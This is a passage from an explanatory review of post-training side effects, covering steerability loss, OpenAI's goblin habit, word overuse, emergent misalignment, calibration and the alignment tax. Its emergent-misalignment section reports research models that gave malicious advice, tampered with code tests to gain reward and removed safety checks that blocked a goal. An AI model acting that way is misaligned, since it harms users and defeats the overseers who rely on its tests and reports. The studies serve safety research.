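- **Steering:** The prompt describes one pole as a principle and tells the model to follow it without exception. A question counts as steerable only if the model follows this instruction for both poles.
- **Recognition:** The prompt gives the same principle, but asks which action fits it and explains that the model's own preference doesn't matter. Again, the model must be right for both poles.

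Random guessing would score about 25% on steering and recognition, while always choosing the trained side would score zero. These are the averages for Llama-3.1 on held-out questions:

| | Before training | After SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained side chosen by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerable in both directions | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognised for both poles | 76% | 11% | 94% |

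The default starts at 50% because the average includes a run trained towards each pole. After SFT, the models followed instructions to take the trained side but almost never those to take the other side. Steerability had already fallen to 27% after 48 of more than 1,300 updates. The effect extended beyond the training topics. On work and family questions, the final models chose the trained side 99% of the time and steerability was about 1%.

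The loss was smaller when the models answered in their own words. A language model judge scored these responses from 1 to 7, with 7 fully expressing the requested view and 4 favouring neither side. When the prompt asked for the view the models were trained against, the average score fell from 6.28 to 5.12. A model that almost never selected the opposing answer could therefore still argue for it, though less consistently. The models' default position also moved towards the trained side in free-form responses, even though all the training used multiple-choice questions.

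### Different training methods

After DPO training, GPT-4.1 mini's default answers collapsed almost completely onto the trained view at every strength of optimisation tested. Its steerability, meaning its ability to take the other side when prompted, stayed above 80% at β = 0.5 but fell below 25% at β = 20. A developer can therefore train a strong default and still keep most of the model's ability to take the other side.

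After RLHF, Llama-3.1 chose the trained side by default on 52% of questions at β = 5, 69% at β = 20 and 92% at β = 1,000. The researchers also trained reward models on preference labels with different levels of disagreement. At β = 1,000, the model chose the trained side by default on 93% of questions when the labels were split 75/25, about the same as with unanimous labels, and on 70% when they were split 55/45. The reward model trained on the 75/25 data scored the majority side higher on nearly every question, so the policy's rewards carried almost no information about the quarter of labels that favored the other side.

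Steerability in multiple-choice questions fell faster at higher β, but in free-form responses, weaker optimisation produced less steerable models. The average steering score for free-form responses ended at 4.31 for β = 10 and 5.38 for β = 1,000.

The RLHF results are harder to interpret. At β = 10, the final models gave the two answer letters a combined probability of only 13%, so the multiple-choice scores describe responses that the models would rarely produce. The training objective compared only the two listed answers, so it didn't prevent the models from shifting probability to other responses. The SFT result is more reliable because steerability was also no higher than 0.9% in the six runs whose models still gave the letters at least 80% of the probability.

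### Failing to recognise the requested view

Steering a model toward a requested view can fail because the model doesn't identify the answer that fits the view, or because it identifies the answer but doesn't give it. Dierking and colleagues found that most steering failures came with recognition failures. On a smaller set of questions, the model recognised both answers but still didn't follow the instruction.

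They then took the final Llama-3.1 models from SFT and trained them only on recognition questions. Steerability rose to 95% (right column of the table), and the models still chose the side from the original training on 90% of neutral questions, though this share varied between runs and fell to 35% in one. Steering in free-form responses also recovered, to slightly above its original level.

This recovery suggests that SFT had masked the opposing view without erasing it. The recognition score after SFT also suggests this. At 11%, it is below random guessing, which means the models were often picking the same answer for both principles. They may have learned to choose the trained answer whenever a prompt looked like a CDEval question, regardless of the instructions in it. Recognition training would undo this, and its prompts are worded much like the steering prompts. The researchers acknowledge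 this similarity and say their experiment doesn't establish that losing recognition causes the loss of steerability.

A second experiment weakens the evidence that losing recognition causes the drop in steerability. The researchers used 719 political questions on which most very liberal Democrats and most very conservative Republicans gave opposite answers. Before training, the model already gave the liberal answer to 82% of held-out questions. After SFT towards one group or the other, steerability fell from 46% to 31% even though recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Recognition training then raised both to about 65%, so it is a promising fix even where a loss of recognition can't explain the drop in steerability.

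### Setting a target for the default

Recognition training restores access to other views but leaves the default narrow. To control the default itself, Dierking and colleagues let the developer choose a target distribution, which specifies how often each perspective should appear in responses to a given kind of prompt. Training then maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL(policy ‖ reference) − (1/η) × KL(shares of perspectives ‖ target)

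A smaller η makes departures from the target more costly. For the ideal policy, the share of each perspective is proportional to

(share under ordinary RLHF)^(1−α) × (target share)^α, with α = β / (β + η)

Suppose ordinary RLHF would express one view in 99% of responses and another in 1%, and the target is an even split.

| α | Share of the first view | Share of the second view |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1% |
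| 0.5 | 91% | 9% |
| 0.9 | 61% | 39% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

The target changes only how often each view appears. Among responses that express the same view, the relative probabilities stay as ordinary RLHF would set them, so the policy still favours the better-scoring ones. Stronger optimisation also can't eliminate a view that the target includes. If every response expressing one view scores exactly one point more than every response expressing the other, ordinary RLHF drives the lower-scoring view's probability towards zero as β grows. With an even target and η = 1, that probability levels off at 27%.

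The practical version is called stance-distribution matching. One language model judge decides which prompts raise the chosen value, and another rates the stance of each response on a seven-point scale. The method compares the target with the mix of stances across all those prompts, because estimating a separate distribution for each prompt would need many more samples. A policy can therefore meet the target by taking one side on some questions and the other side on the rest.

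In two preliminary runs, the researchers rewarded the model for choosing one pole of one value dimension and set a target for its stances on another. In the first run, the model's probability of choosing competitive achievement rose from 43% to 97%, while the KL divergence between its stances on power distance and the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, the probability of choosing indulgence rose from 82% to 91%, and the divergence for individualism fell from 1.12 to 0.67. Progress was slower in the second run partly because many questions involved both values, so the reward and the target conflicted. The researchers have not yet tested whether the method also preserves steerability.

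### How far the results apply to deployed models

Dierking and colleagues don't claim that their experiment reproduces the training of a deployed assistant. They trained each model on a single value, using two-option questions and a consistent signal in one direction, while commercial post-training combines many goals and kinds of prompt. They ran each setting only once, so they don't know how much the results would vary with the random seed. The steering prompts stated the desired principle outright, whereas a real user's perspective may emerge only over a long conversation.

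Bhatia and colleagues report that standard preference pairs seldom contrast values, so preference training is less likely to produce such a one-sided signal and a collapse as severe as the one on CDEval. Instruction data can lean heavily towards one stance, however, and Sorensen and colleagues found weaker steerability in models that companies had released. It is therefore credible that training reduces steerability outside the laboratory, but the size of the effect there is unknown.

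### The case for a narrow default

A narrow default has practical advantages. Most prompts don't say which values should guide the answer, and a developer can test and describe a model more easily if it handles such prompts consistently. Sampling a stance at random would serve someone who asks once poorly, because they would see only one view and wouldn't know that the next user might get the opposite. Dierking and colleagues accept a narrow default as a fallback, provided the model departs from it when the context calls for something else.

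Santurkar and colleagues warn that a model that matched public opinion would also reproduce the public's prejudices, and that making models easy to steer could create echo chambers. They offer their similarity scores as a way to find groups whose views a model misrepresents, and advise developers against maximising the scores.

With stance-distribution matching, the developer also has to choose the target, and Dierking and colleagues leave open how to do so. Even an apparently neutral choice involves judgement. Both of their targets gave the two sides equal weight, but one put 20% of responses at the extremes of the scale and the other put 50% there. Neither gave any weight to the middle score, so a response that presented both sides evenly counted as a departure from the target. Lake and colleagues had described that kind of response as a way to represent several views at once.

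## Do trained habits stay in the setting where they were rewarded?

Developers often train a behaviour for particular conditions, such as a playful style for users who have chosen one. But a model has a single set of weights, so training it under one condition can change its responses under others. In Dierking and colleagues' experiment, training on some topics also shifted the models' stance on work and family, which the training questions didn't cover. OpenAI has documented a more trivial case in ChatGPT.

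### OpenAI's goblins

ChatGPT used to offer a personality called "Nerdy". Choosing it placed an instruction before the conversation that told the model to be an enthusiastic mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". During training, a separate reward encouraged this style. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the model's increasingly frequent mentions of goblins to that reward.

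In November 2025, after users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, OpenAI began checking the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates, which did not look alarming at the time.

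The words became more common again with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where they appeared. Only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses used the Nerdy personality, but those responses contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent per response with Nerdy as without it. The instruction to be playful explains part of the difference, but a third of the mentions came from conversations without that instruction.

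The researchers then used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither word. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the Nerdy reward tended to score the responses with either word higher. They also tracked mentions of goblins and gremlins during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, even though the reward applied only with the prompt.

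Suppose that before training, the word appears in 2% of responses with the prompt and 0.02% without it, and that training triples both rates, to 6% and 0.06%. This is roughly what would happen if training raised the word's log-odds by the same amount everywhere. The prompt would then determine how common the word was at the start but have little effect on its proportional increase.

OpenAI describes a loop that could make the habit grow further:

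1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the responses that score well contain a distinctive word.
3. The model uses that word more often in the responses it writes during training.
4. Developers reuse some of those responses as SFT data.
5. The next round of training makes the word more probable still.

A search of the SFT data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were overused, although most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

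OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered training data containing creature words. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. It never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. For Codex, OpenAI resorted to a written instruction. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes it as forbidding the model to mention such creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". An instruction like this suppresses the habit but leaves it in the weights. OpenAI published a command that lets Codex users remove the instruction and see the goblins return.

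### Which steps did OpenAI demonstrate?

In the audit, responses with creature words usually scored higher on the Nerdy reward, but the words themselves may not have raised the scores, because those responses may also have been more playful in other ways. Adding a mention of a goblin to an existing response and scoring it again would test this. The distinction matters little for explaining how the habit grew, because a trait can grow when the responses that contain it score well for another reason, as happened with length in the forecasting experiment.

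The evidence that the habit spread beyond Nerdy is weaker. OpenAI writes only that it "suggests" a transfer from Nerdy training. Another reward, or a change in the data, could have raised mentions under both conditions. The fall in mentions after March doesn't settle the question, because removing a prompt that encourages goblin mentions would reduce them regardless of what caused the habit. The direct test would be to train the model twice, with and without the Nerdy reward, and compare its responses to ordinary prompts, but OpenAI doesn't report doing this.

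The last two steps of the loop are also inferences. The search found examples with the words in GPT-5.5's SFT data, but OpenAI doesn't state what share of those examples came from earlier models or how much training on them changed the model. The loop would explain the rise in GPT-5.5, which had no Nerdy prompt, but so would direct transfer during reinforcement learning.

### When one model's outputs train the next

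Copying alone would not make a habit grow indefinitely. Suppose a word appears in 0.1% of responses and reinforcement learning triples its odds. If developers then use those responses as SFT data, the next model will initially use the word in about 0.3% of its responses. Another round of the same reward brings it to 0.9%, and a third to 2.6%. If the developers drop the reward after the first round, imitation keeps the word at about 0.3%. They also have to filter the data to reduce it, so it made sense for OpenAI to do both.

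When training data is public, researchers can look for the origin of such a habit, though they don't always find it. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 language models to "pick a word", and 46% of the answers were "serendipity". To see when the word appears, Parikh repeated the request about 200 times at each stage of OLMo 3.1 32B, a larger relative of the Olmo 3 models discussed above.

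| Stage | Answers that were "serendipity" |
|---|---|
| Base | 0% |
| SFT | 14% |
| DPO | 7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 2% |

In this model, SFT introduced the habit and the later stages reduced it. Yet "serendipity" occurs in only 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples. In the tool-use examples, a simulated random-word tool returns it 21 times, more than any other word. Parikh calls this link correlational, and nobody has retrained the model without those examples.

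SFT may also have strengthened preferences that the base model already had. For 96 requests such as "Name a tree", Parikh compared the probabilities that OLMo's base model gave to the answers most popular among the 105 models. The base model already ranked the most popular of these first for 68% of the requests. SFT left that figure unchanged but concentrated more probability on the popular answers. Some of the apparent shift at SFT also comes from the model learning to answer the question at all.

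The same study includes DeepSeek-V3-0324, which its developers deliberately trained partly on the responses of a reasoning model in the same family. It gave the same answer eight times out of eight in 35 of the 96 categories, while DeepSeek-V3.2, a later descendant of the same base model, did so in 7. Parikh attributes the gap to training after the base model. But V3.2 also had continued training and a new reinforcement learning recipe, so the comparison can't show that training on another model's responses made V3-0324 repetitive.

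### Why do models overuse words like "delve"?

The goblin habit came from one identifiable reward, but the origin of better-known verbal habits is less clear. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) searched 26.7 million abstracts from the biomedical database PubMed for words whose use had risen sharply between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason, which excluded words such as "omicron". They then had GPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. Twenty-one of the rising words were also significantly more common in GPT-3.5's versions than in the originals. One was "delves", which had risen from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words in the PubMed abstracts.

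These words were not especially common in news text, Wikipedia or older scientific abstracts, so ordinary pretraining text is an unlikely source. Juzek and Ward also did not find them especially common in any regional variety of English, which counts against a popular theory that "delve" came from Nigerian annotators. In their first test of human preferences, participants in India slightly preferred abstracts without the 21 words, but the difference was not significant and came mostly from abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence. People may already have associated that word with ChatGPT.

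In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) gave the first halves of 9,853 abstracts to the base and instruction-following versions of Llama 3.2 3B and compared the continuations.

| Word | Base model, per million words | Instruction-following model, per million words |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 |
| generalizability | 2.4 | 78.5 |
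| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |

The instruction-following model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of them more often than the human-written second halves of the abstracts. Post-training therefore moved the model's word use away from human usage. The comparison can't separate the effects of preference training and instruction tuning, because the model had gone through both. Juzek and Ward consider preference training the more plausible cause because nothing was known to link instruction tuning to overused words. The "serendipity" result is a reason to doubt that assumption.

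A repeat of the preference test used better materials. Participants from the Global South, where many annotators live, compared 30 pairs of abstracts of similar length. One abstract in each pair had many of the words that post-training had promoted, and the other had few. Participants preferred the abstract with more of these words in 52.4% of 4,039 ratings. Optimisation enlarges small preferences, so even this slight advantage could have a large effect.

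The evidence for that advantage is thin, however. The main test treats every rating as independent, although each participant supplied several. The paper's regression allows for this and gives the same 52.4%, but its reported z value implies a standard error of about 1.6 points. The result is therefore only one and a half standard errors from an even split, a difference that chance could easily produce. The regression's very small p-value comes from testing whether the share is zero, not whether it is 50%. Participants also tended to reject abstracts containing "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, choosing them only 46.6% of the time. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) nevertheless summarises the earlier of these studies as identifying preference training as the most likely origin of such words, which is a stronger claim than the mixed evidence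 supports. The Korean study does derive a useful prediction from the idea, which is that if mostly English preference data is responsible, models should overuse translations of the same words in other languages.

Other evidence points to both stages of training. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) studied a Mandarin construction that corrects one idea by replacing it with another, as in "the problem is not the processor, but the disk". Five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as human writers. Of 307 uses, 52.8% were correct but unnecessary. In 28.0% the answer had already settled the point, and in 24.1% nothing had raised the idea that the sentence rejected. Three of five reward models scored this construction higher than the same sentence in reverse order, even when a separate judge rated the two versions equal in quality.

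The construction became more common after SFT in all five families of open models that Peng and colleagues examined. It increased again after DPO in the two families with a DPO release. In those families' preference data, the preferred responses contained it 15% and 27% more often than the rejected ones. But most of the open models still used it less than people do, so these increases don't account for its frequency in commercial models. The comparison is observational, and Peng and colleagues propose controlled retraining to find the cause.

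### Harmful behaviour after narrow training

Harmful behavior can also spread beyond the setting where it was trained, which is more serious than a word turning up in the wrong conversation. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 Python tasks with insecure solutions. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they named emergent misalignment.

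In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to incorrect advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each question, it wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers. They tested these models with 44 unrelated prompts and counted a response as misaligned if it showed intent to harm or control people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

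| Training | Result on the unrelated prompts |
|---|---|
| Correct advice or secure code | No broad misalignment |
| Incorrect advice, obvious or subtle | Broad misalignment, slightly more after subtle errors |
| Insecure code | Broad misalignment, at a lower rate than after bad advice |
| Reinforcement learning that rewards wrong answers | Broad misalignment in many of the fields tested |

The correct answers serve as a control because they cover the same questions as the wrong ones. They show that fine-tuning on a narrow subject is not enough to cause the effect. In these SFT experiments, a version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the version with it.

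Misalignment also appeared when Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini with reinforcement learning, giving higher scores to inaccurate responses. The model received only scores for its own responses. This rules out another explanation, that misalignment comes from SFT copying subtle traces of a malicious author in written bad answers. The misalignment was stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training.

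### Two explanations

Wang and colleagues propose that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model learned in pretraining. A malicious or sarcastic character is more likely to give bad advice than a careful assistant is, so making such a character more likely is an efficient way to fit examples of bad advice. The model then shows the character's other traits too.

To test this, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activations into many separate features, and looked for features that became more active after the harmful fine-tuning. One of them was normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this "toxic persona" feature to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment, which is good evidence that the feature helps control the behaviour. The misaligned versions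 of o3-mini also sometimes mentioned such a character in their written reasoning, including a "bad boy persona".

The alternative explanation is forgetting: further training on unusual data may overwrite the safe behaviour that post-training added, and some of what remains may resemble the pretrained model's behaviour. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found some support for this in Qwen models. On two large sets of questions, the fine-tuned models' harmlessness scores were weakly correlated with the pretrained model's (about 0.3 on average), so questions that drew harmful answers from one were somewhat more likely to draw them from the other. But the overall scores usually differed, so the fine-tuned models had not simply reverted to the pretrained model's behaviour.

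Zhang and colleagues trained models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each question. Both sets caused broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers caused more. This is their most awkward result for the persona account, since it shows that training on good answers can also misalign a model. One possible reason is that forum posts may differ a great deal from what an assistant would write. The correct answers in Wang and colleagues' experiment came from GPT-4o itself, so learning to imitate them may not have changed it much. This explanation is compatible with the persona account, since a model could lose some of its assistant behaviour and adopt another character in its place.

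### How far this applies to ordinary post-training

The researchers made these datasets bad on purpose. Each had thousands of examples from one field, all showing the same fault, and the researchers trained a finished assistant on nothing else. An ordinary SFT dataset covers many subjects, and its developers try to keep such examples out. Emergent misalignment shows that narrow training can have broad effects, but it gives no estimate of how often ordinary training does, and it is no evidence that rewarding long or agreeable answers makes a model malicious. The comparison with goblins is also loose, because in ChatGPT the same habit appeared under new conditions, while these experiments produced a different and worse behaviour.

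Mixing in other data can weaken the effect, but the amount needed varies. Wang and colleagues found misalignment when a quarter of the health answers were subtly wrong, while insecure code had to make up three quarters of its dataset to have this effect. *Activation Oracles* (2025) combined harmful advice with an equal amount of ordinary chat data. Five of the six resulting models showed negligible misalignment, and the sixth, trained on risky financial advice, gave misaligned responses 18% of the time. These models were smaller (8 or 9 billion parameters), so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

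Experiments with naturally flawed data come closer to what a developer might do by accident. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written code and answers, both the good and the bad datasets produced some misaligned responses, but mainly in models that had also become incoherent. The rate was below 1% in models that stayed coherent. The version of GPT-4o without safety training already gave misaligned responses to 7% of the test before fine-tuning, and about half of these were unprompted suggestions of suicide. Fine-tuning it on harmless human data as much as tripled that rate. The new responses were mostly of the same kinds as before, so the training had worsened an existing fault rather than causing general misalignment.

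Reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, can arise during normal reinforcement learning without anyone intending it. Wang and colleagues examined a model from the o3-mini family that had learned to tamper with the tests for its code in about 80% of attempts, along with a copy of GPT-4o fine-tuned on examples of similar cheating. Both scored 0% on the 44 prompts, which test for open malice, but they gave confident answers to questions that required tools they didn't have, and removed safety checks that blocked a goal, more often than models trained on the same kind of tasks without cheating.

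Good behaviour can spread too. After training GPT-4o on insecure code, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct but unrelated health advice lowered the score to 0.5%. The model fine-tuned on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one fine-tuned on secure code, so the health advice had mostly suppressed the wider misbehaviour and left more of the original habit.

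## Do post-trained models become less reliable?

Post-training makes a model more likely to answer correctly on the first attempt. But it also tends to make the model's confidence a poorer guide to whether an answer is right, and it can weaken skills that the training doesn't cover.

### Calibration before and after post-training

A well-calibrated model is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. To draw a calibration curve, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and plot the share of right answers in each bin against the average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Here is an invented example with 100 answers:

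| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 0.15 |
| 60% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 0.05 |

ECE = 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11

A model can have an ECE of zero even if its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to doubt. This model is right 67 times in 100, so it could reach zero by giving every answer a confidence of 67%. Researchers therefore often report the Brier score too, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. A constant 67% scores 0.22, while confidences of 75% and 55% for the two groups score 0.21.

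The best-known comparison is in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023). OpenAI compared the probabilities GPT-4 gave to answer letters on part of the multiple-choice test MMLU with how often those answers were correct. The base model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but OpenAI found that post-training "hurts calibration significantly". The comparison covers post-training as a whole, so it doesn't separate the effect of instruction tuning from that of RLHF.

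Newer open models follow the same pattern. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
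| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

All six models became more accurate but worse calibrated. Their Brier scores also got worse, so the blind spot in ECE doesn't explain the result. Gemma 3 4B's calibration error of 0.42 is what a model with 58% accuracy would get if it always gave its chosen answer a probability of 100%.

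The post-trained figures come from prompts in the chat format, which marks the user's and assistant's turns. To check whether the format was responsible for the worse calibration, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also gave the post-trained models the plain prompts they had used for the base models. Average ECE still rose by 0.13 with plain prompts, compared with 0.16 with the chat format, so most of the increase did not depend on the format.

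### Why confidence rises faster than accuracy

The pretraining and SFT losses are both proper, meaning they are lowest when a model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. According to *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), reinforcement learning instead encourages a model to put its probability on the most preferred answers.

Suppose that on some type of question, the base model gives its favourite answer a probability of 70% and a single alternative 30%, and each turns out to be right exactly that often. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The model can't tell which questions are the exceptions, so the favourite earns 0.7 on average and the alternative 0.3. The reweighting formula then gives these results:

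| β | Probability of the favourite | How often the favourite is right | Accuracy of a sampled answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 58% |
| 5 | 95% | 70% | 68% |
| 10 | 99% | 70% | 70% |

Because the model stops sampling the alternative, it gives more right answers, but the probability it assigns to an answer no longer matches how often that answer is right. This example doesn't depend on biased labellers, since a perfectly accurate automatic check would have the same effect.

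*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral 7B, counting different wordings of the same answer as one answer. The base model and a version with SFT alone, both trained with a proper loss, were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through DPO. Even base models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. But SFT is not always harmless, since *BaseCal* (2026) cites earlier evidence of overconfidence after instruction tuning as well as after RLHF.

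Reward models can add to the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a study by Leng and colleagues in which reward models often gave higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they were correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that benchmarks also favor confident answers, because most of them give zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right then scores 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would lose 0.6 points on average, and guessing would score better than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right was above 50%.

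### Asking the model how sure it is

A common reply is that token probabilities are the wrong place to look, because a post-trained model can state its confidence in words. Tian and colleagues tested this with five commercial and open models on factual questions. For comparison, they drew ten answers to each question and took the share that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence, since many of the commercial models didn't reveal their token probabilities. They then asked each model to state a probability, either with a single guess or after listing four guesses. These are the calibration errors on SciQ, a set of school science questions:

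| Model | From ten samples | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

Most of the improvement on SciQ came from having the model consider alternatives before it judged its first choice. On TriviaQA, having ChatGPT state a probability for a single guess was enough to halve its error, from 0.140 to 0.068. Writing out reasoning first did not improve the stated confidence.

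Tian and colleagues mainly compared ways of questioning a post-trained model, so their study doesn't show that stated confidence restores the base model's calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the base and post-trained versions of six models for a percentage, and the average ECE was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the post-trained ones in the chat format. They asked about each question's four options in turn, and only one was correct, so a model that answered "96%" every time would have an error of 0.71, which is Gemma 3 4B's score. The two studies are compatible because a model may state a sensible probability for the answer it has chosen and still fail to reject answers it wouldn't have chosen.

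The same researchers found that a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They put identical answers in either the assistant's turn or the user's turn and asked the model how likely each was to be correct. Confidence averaged 16 to 27 percentage points higher for answers in the assistant's turn, depending on how they asked. This is surprising, given these models' reputation for agreeing with users. It also suggests a simple fix, which is to copy the model's answer into a user message before asking about it. This lowered ECE by 0.10 to 0.26 on average.

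### Repairing calibration

Other repairs adjust the probabilities or retrain the model. Temperature scaling uses a single fitted number to flatten all of a model's probabilities. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), it reduced a DPO model's calibration error from 0.195 to 0.113, while fine-tuning designed to improve calibration reduced it to 0.024. When the model was trained for calibration alone, the error fell almost to zero, but accuracy dropped to 25%, the level of random guessing.

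The base model can also be used to correct the post-trained model's confidence, because it often still has the calibration that post-training removed. *BaseCal* recovers confidence from the models' internal activations, and *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) adjusts the post-trained model's confidence without changing its weights. Both need access to the base model, which developers of commercial systems seldom release. The second paper warns that better calibration may lead users to trust answers that are still wrong.

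Users of commercial models can fit a correction on labelled examples of their own task. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) did this for the confidence that GPT-5-mini stated when rating humour. The ECE fell from 0.329 to 0.031, but the Brier score fell only from 0.337 to 0.235, slightly better than the 0.25 that results from giving every answer a confidence of 50%. The correction removed most of the overconfidence, but the model's confidence still did little to distinguish right ratings from wrong ones.

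### The alignment tax

Ouyang and colleagues used the term "alignment tax" for the skills that InstructGPT lost in becoming a better assistant. They worried that people who need those skills might choose a more capable, unaligned model instead. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as the pretrained model's score on a general test minus the aligned model's score.

Their remedy, mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, adds a term to the RLHF objective:

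average reward − KL penalty + γ × average log-probability of pretraining text

They set γ to 27.8. The table gives results for the largest models, with worked examples in the prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | After SFT | After RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2, reading comprehension | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reading with arithmetic | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
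| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Without worked examples, the remedy helped much less on DROP, where the score fell from 27.5 to 15.8 after SFT and was 15.2 after the full procedure. Part of that fall may reflect wording, because DROP's score depends on overlap with a very short target answer and an assistant may reply in a sentence. The remedy also doubled the training time. The share of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative was lower with the remedy (69%) than without it (75%), though both figures were far above GPT-3's 25%.

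A heavier KL penalty did not work as a substitute. Ouyang and colleagues raised its weight to 100 times the default, with the pretrained model as the reference, but the losses on reading comprehension remained and the reward fell sharply. This is probably because the penalty compares the two models only on responses to the training prompts, which were mostly requests to an assistant, while pretraining text covers far more kinds of writing.

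Whether post-training lowers performance depends on the model and the test. OpenAI compared the base and RLHF versions of GPT-4 on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams. The base version averaged 73.7% and the RLHF version 74.0%, but scores on individual exams moved in both directions. Chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%, for example, while microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%. Some of these changes are probably noise, but similar averages don't show that RLHF preserved every skill.

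Alignment still reduces some abilities of smaller models in some experiments. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) increases a setting that controls how strongly alignment affects the model's outputs. In a model built on Qwen2.5 7B, the TruthfulQA score rose from 56.4 to 61.1, but the score on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, fell from 82.2 to 65.5. The paper describes the overall loss of reasoning as slight, which doesn't fit a fall of 17 points. With Llama 3.1 8B, the same change lowered the GSM8K score by only 2 points.

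Newer remedies restrict the training updates. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* removes the part of each safety update that would, to a first approximation, raise the loss on a set of reference texts. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) limits how far SFT can move the model in one step, much as PPO does in reinforcement learning. The paper reports that scores on tests including GSM8K and MMLU fell severely under ordinary SFT and fell less with the limit.

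Developers now train models directly on mathematics, code and factual questions, so post-trained models usually score higher than base models on those subjects, as in the MMLU table above. The losses are more likely to appear in skills that the training leaves out, which standard benchmarks may not cover.

### Errors that people believe

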